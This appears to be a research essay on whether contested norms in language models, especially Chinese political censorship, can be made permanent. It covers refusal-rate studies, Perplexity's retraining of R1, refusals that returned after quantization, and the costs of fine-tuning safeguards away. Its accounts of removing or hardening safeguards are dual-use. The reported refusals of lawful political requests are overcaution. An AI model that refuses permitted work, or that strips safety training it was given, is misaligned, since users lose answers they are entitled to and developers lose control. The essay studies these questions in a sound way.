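### A subject left out of pretraining

A developer who wanted a contested norm to last would therefore do better to leave a subject out of the pretraining data than to train the model to refuse to discuss it. If the data contained no account of a massacre that a government denies, the model would have no refusal to undo, and it would either fail to answer questions about the event or give the official version. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology, and models trained without certain history might conceivably be as resistant.

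Filtering a massacre out of a model's training data probably would not keep it out permanently, because people who remember the massacre often have memoirs, newspapers and court records that they can use to retrain the model. Filtering also seems less durable for a subject this narrow, since a model that has already learned about armies, protests and governments in general has little left to learn about one massacre. Removing a country's entire modern history would be harder to repair, but users would soon notice that the model could not answer ordinary questions.

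Many people could paste a memoir into the prompt instead of retraining the model. That corrects the model for only one conversation, and only for someone who already has the memoir. Connecting the model to a search engine would help more people, unless the same government also censors the search results.

Public texts are least useful to people who don't know anything is missing. A student who has never heard of the massacre has no reason to search for it or give the model a source about it. A refusal would at least show the student that the subject is sensitive. An omission can persist because few people know enough to object, even if it would be easy to correct.

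### Censorship in Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models offer the best practical test of these arguments, because China's content rules cover contested political subjects and several Chinese developers release their weights. In Pan and Xu's tests with Chinese-language prompts, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and BaiChuan, also Chinese, refused 60%, while the non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or technical weakness cannot fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their observational study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

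Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. These models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, where criticism often survived but calls for collective action did not.

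Liu and colleagues had weaker evidence when they compared models by country of origin. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when they reassigned the country labels in every possible way, about 24% of the assignments produced a difference at least that large.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models assist with information operations such as propaganda campaigns, found that some newer models comply much less often when the requested content is critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of requests for content critical of China. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ten of the 19 models tested had drops of less than 10 points.

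Some of this censorship is outside the weights and does not stay with a downloaded copy. A content filter on Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, which could account for up to 27.5 of Kimi K3's 64 points. Liu and colleagues also found the China effect among open-weight models, although that group contained only two small models. Neither study involved retraining the models, so the results cannot show whether political refusals have become harder to remove.

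### What R1 1776 changed

In February 2025, the American AI company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the full 671-billion-parameter R1 retrained to remove the Chinese government's censorship. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages but did not disclose the sources of the new answers. Users therefore exchanged one organisation's choices for another's, which they could not fully inspect.

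On the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity reported that the model remained fully "uncensored" and that its mathematics and reasoning were on par with the original's. If that is right, a company removed a politically important norm from a very large model without noticeably damaging its abilities.

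The China Media Project, an outside group that studies Chinese media, got less favourable results when it tested Perplexity's free version for *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025). The model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. It still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China since ancient times and praised the government's record in Xinjiang, where human rights abuses are well documented.

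These answers were not refusals. A model can stop refusing questions and still repeat the official position, which a test that looks mainly for evasion may miss. People who object to a norm may find it easier to get answers from a model than to change the outlook behind them, which may take much more data in every language they use.

### Refusals that came back

R1 1776 also had a less expected problem. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed an automated way to list the topics a model refuses. They first tested it on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data are public, and it found 83% of the 36 topics in those data. They then applied it to a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776.

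The uncompressed model refused none of the politically sensitive topics in question, but a compressed copy refused ten groups of them. The compression method, called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, in this case eight instead of 16. This cuts the memory needed for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model from about 140 gigabytes to 70 but also introduces small rounding errors.

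Perplexity evaluated the uncompressed model during development, but its public service ran a compressed version. A company engineer confirmed this to Rager and colleagues, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The China Media Project published its test in March, so compression might explain some of what it found. It probably does not explain everything, because the compressed model in the later study behaved differently in both English and Chinese, while the China Media Project found problems mainly in Chinese.

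The forum post *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* offers the plausible guess that retraining taught the model not to refuse through a mechanism so brittle that rounding errors broke it. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity, which predicts a return to pretraining behaviour, does not fit well, because the 70-billion-parameter model descends from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which did discuss the Chinese political topics. The refusals came from DeepSeek's later fine-tuning, so compression restored a norm that the model had acquired after pretraining.

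The removal of a norm can therefore be as fragile as its protection. This matters most to people with little hardware, since they have the strongest reason to use compressed copies. The page for R1 1776 listed 12 compressed versions of the full model, and nobody appears to have published a check of whether refusals return in each one. But users can fix this by testing the copy they intend to run and retraining it if necessary, so it does not make the original norm permanent.

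### What retraining costs

Whether a norm is permanent depends on who wants to change it and what they can afford. Let B be a person's budget, and let each C be the cost of one way out. The norm is locked in for that person only if:

min(C_retrain, C_prompt, C_switch, C_new) > B

Users who reject a contested norm in a model could retrain the model, supply the missing material in a prompt, switch to another model or train a new one. Each option takes money, time and skill, and carries legal risk. Tamper resistance mainly makes retraining harder.

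Most published figures are for small models. The first row of the table is Rosati and colleagues' own estimate. The other rows combine computing times reported by O'Brien and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues with an assumed rental price of $3 to $6 an hour for one high-end processor.

| Training | Parameters | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 7 billion | 1.40 Canadian dollars |
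| The longest attacks on a filtered model | 6.9 billion | $100 to $200 |
| Pretraining a new model | 6.9 billion | $60,000 to $120,000 |

These figures leave out wages, failed attempts and data collection. Even so, a determined individual could pay the first two amounts, and a small organisation might manage the third. Pretraining costs nearly 600 times as much as the attacks on the filtered model, so safeguards have a lot of room to improve. But the cost of pretraining also sets a rough limit, because once removing a safeguard costs as much as training an equally capable model without it, the developer gains nothing by making the safeguard stronger.

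Larger models cost more to retrain. If the cost of each step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the longest attacks would cost $1,000 to $2,000 on a model with 70 billion parameters. It is not known whether a safeguard on a larger model would also withstand more steps. The full R1 1776 needs about 1,340 gigabytes just to store its weights at 16 bits each, far more memory than a home computer has.

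Costs also fall over time. If computing becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, roughly the recent trend for hardware, a safeguard that costs $1 million to remove today will cost $10,000 after about 14 years:

ln(100) / ln(1.4) ≈ 13.7

Fourteen years is a long time for a political movement to wait, but few people would still want to use a model that old. To entrench a norm for a generation, developers would have to harden each new model and stay ahead of every unhardened rival.

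### Changing models instead

For most people, switching models is much easier than retraining one. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 30.9% of requests on topics that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 4.9% and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. The models' refusals overlapped little, so a user refused by one model could often get an answer from another.

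GPT-5 is a closed alternative, so OpenAI can change its rules or withdraw access. A journalist who needs to keep her questions private may also prefer a model that runs on her own computer. An older open-weight release avoids dependence on OpenAI but may be less capable.

Switching models is also more likely to help with political subjects, because Rager and colleagues found that models differ strongly on politics and behave much more alike on illegal activities. That similarity is reassuring where the shared rule is uncontested. But all four models they compared on a full list of topics, including Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-3.5, refused a group of topics labelled "Sexual and Adult Content". The label is broad and may cover requests that few people would defend, and three of the four models descend from Llama. Still, the result suggests that the novelist would have more trouble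 finding a willing model than someone asking about Tiananmen Square.

### If most models share the norm

Models can come to share a norm without their developers agreeing to it, for example when one model is distilled from another's outputs. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues showing that R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. The China Media Project found an example in Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which a Californian company had trained using R1. In both Chinese and English, the model recommended respecting different perspectives on Taiwan and then insisted that the island is part of China.

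Training text could also entrench a contested norm. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce output that agrees with the state. This can happen even when the state does not regulate the developer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. A Chinese speaker who switches to an American model may therefore get fewer refusals but still encounter some of the same pro-Beijing views.

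How worrying this is depends on how independent the developers are. Suppose there are 20 developers of capable models, and each has a 10% chance of releasing one without a particular durable norm. If they decide independently, the chance that none does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they all rely on the same harm dataset, distil the same model or fear the same lawsuit, that chance could approach 90%, because they would effectively make one decision.

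Lock-in is most plausible in the second situation. Switching models no longer helps, so people have to rely on prompts, retraining or a new model, and tamper resistance makes retraining expensive. Even then, one capable open-weight model without the safeguard would let everybody avoid the norm, and anyone who downloaded it could keep sharing it. Current models are far from this situation on Chinese politics and somewhat closer on explicit fiction. But as far as is publicly known, the shared rules on explicit fiction rest on ordinary safety training, which fine-tuning can undo.

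### Users, organisations and states

A user with no technical skill cannot retrain even an unprotected model, so for her the norm lasts until somebody shares a changed copy or she finds another model. Liu and colleagues draw on research that describes internet censorship as friction. A restriction that determined people can get around may still deter most others. How widespread a restriction is can also be hard to see, because only the person who receives a refusal sees it, whereas researchers can find and count deleted social media posts.

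Organisations with money can change much more, and many people can use a single successfully modified model. The page for R1 1776 recorded 57,030 downloads in one month. But an organisation that can remove a norm may not want to. The China Media Project tested a version of R1 that the chipmaker Nvidia offered to businesses, and found no sign of retraining. In its product information, Nvidia described responsibility for adapting the model as shared with the developers who use it. The China Media Project suggests that the expense of retraining and the lack of any standard requiring it discourage companies from doing it.

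An organisation may also replace one contested norm with another. *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (China Media Project, 2025) describes an apparent adaptation of R1 by Ola, an Indian technology company. Ola's model answered questions on China that the original refused, but it refused questions about anything critical of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Tamper resistance might have prevented that change, but it would then also have preserved the Chinese restrictions. Some people who want open models to remain changeable may find the example uncomfortable, because a developer who can remove one government's norm can also add another's.

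No safeguard in a model's weights would be permanent for a large, wealthy state, which could pay to retrain the model or develop its own. But a state can make a norm last for other people by cutting off their alternatives. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Pan and Xu report that its rules require public AI services to pass a security assessment before release. A state could also punish people for sharing retrained models. Tamper resistance would add most to these controls on private computers that run downloaded models offline, where enforcement is weakest. If it could stop a small group of dissidents who had a few thousand dollars from removing a norm, that norm could become permanent in practice for people in that country, even while people elsewhere removed it from the same model.
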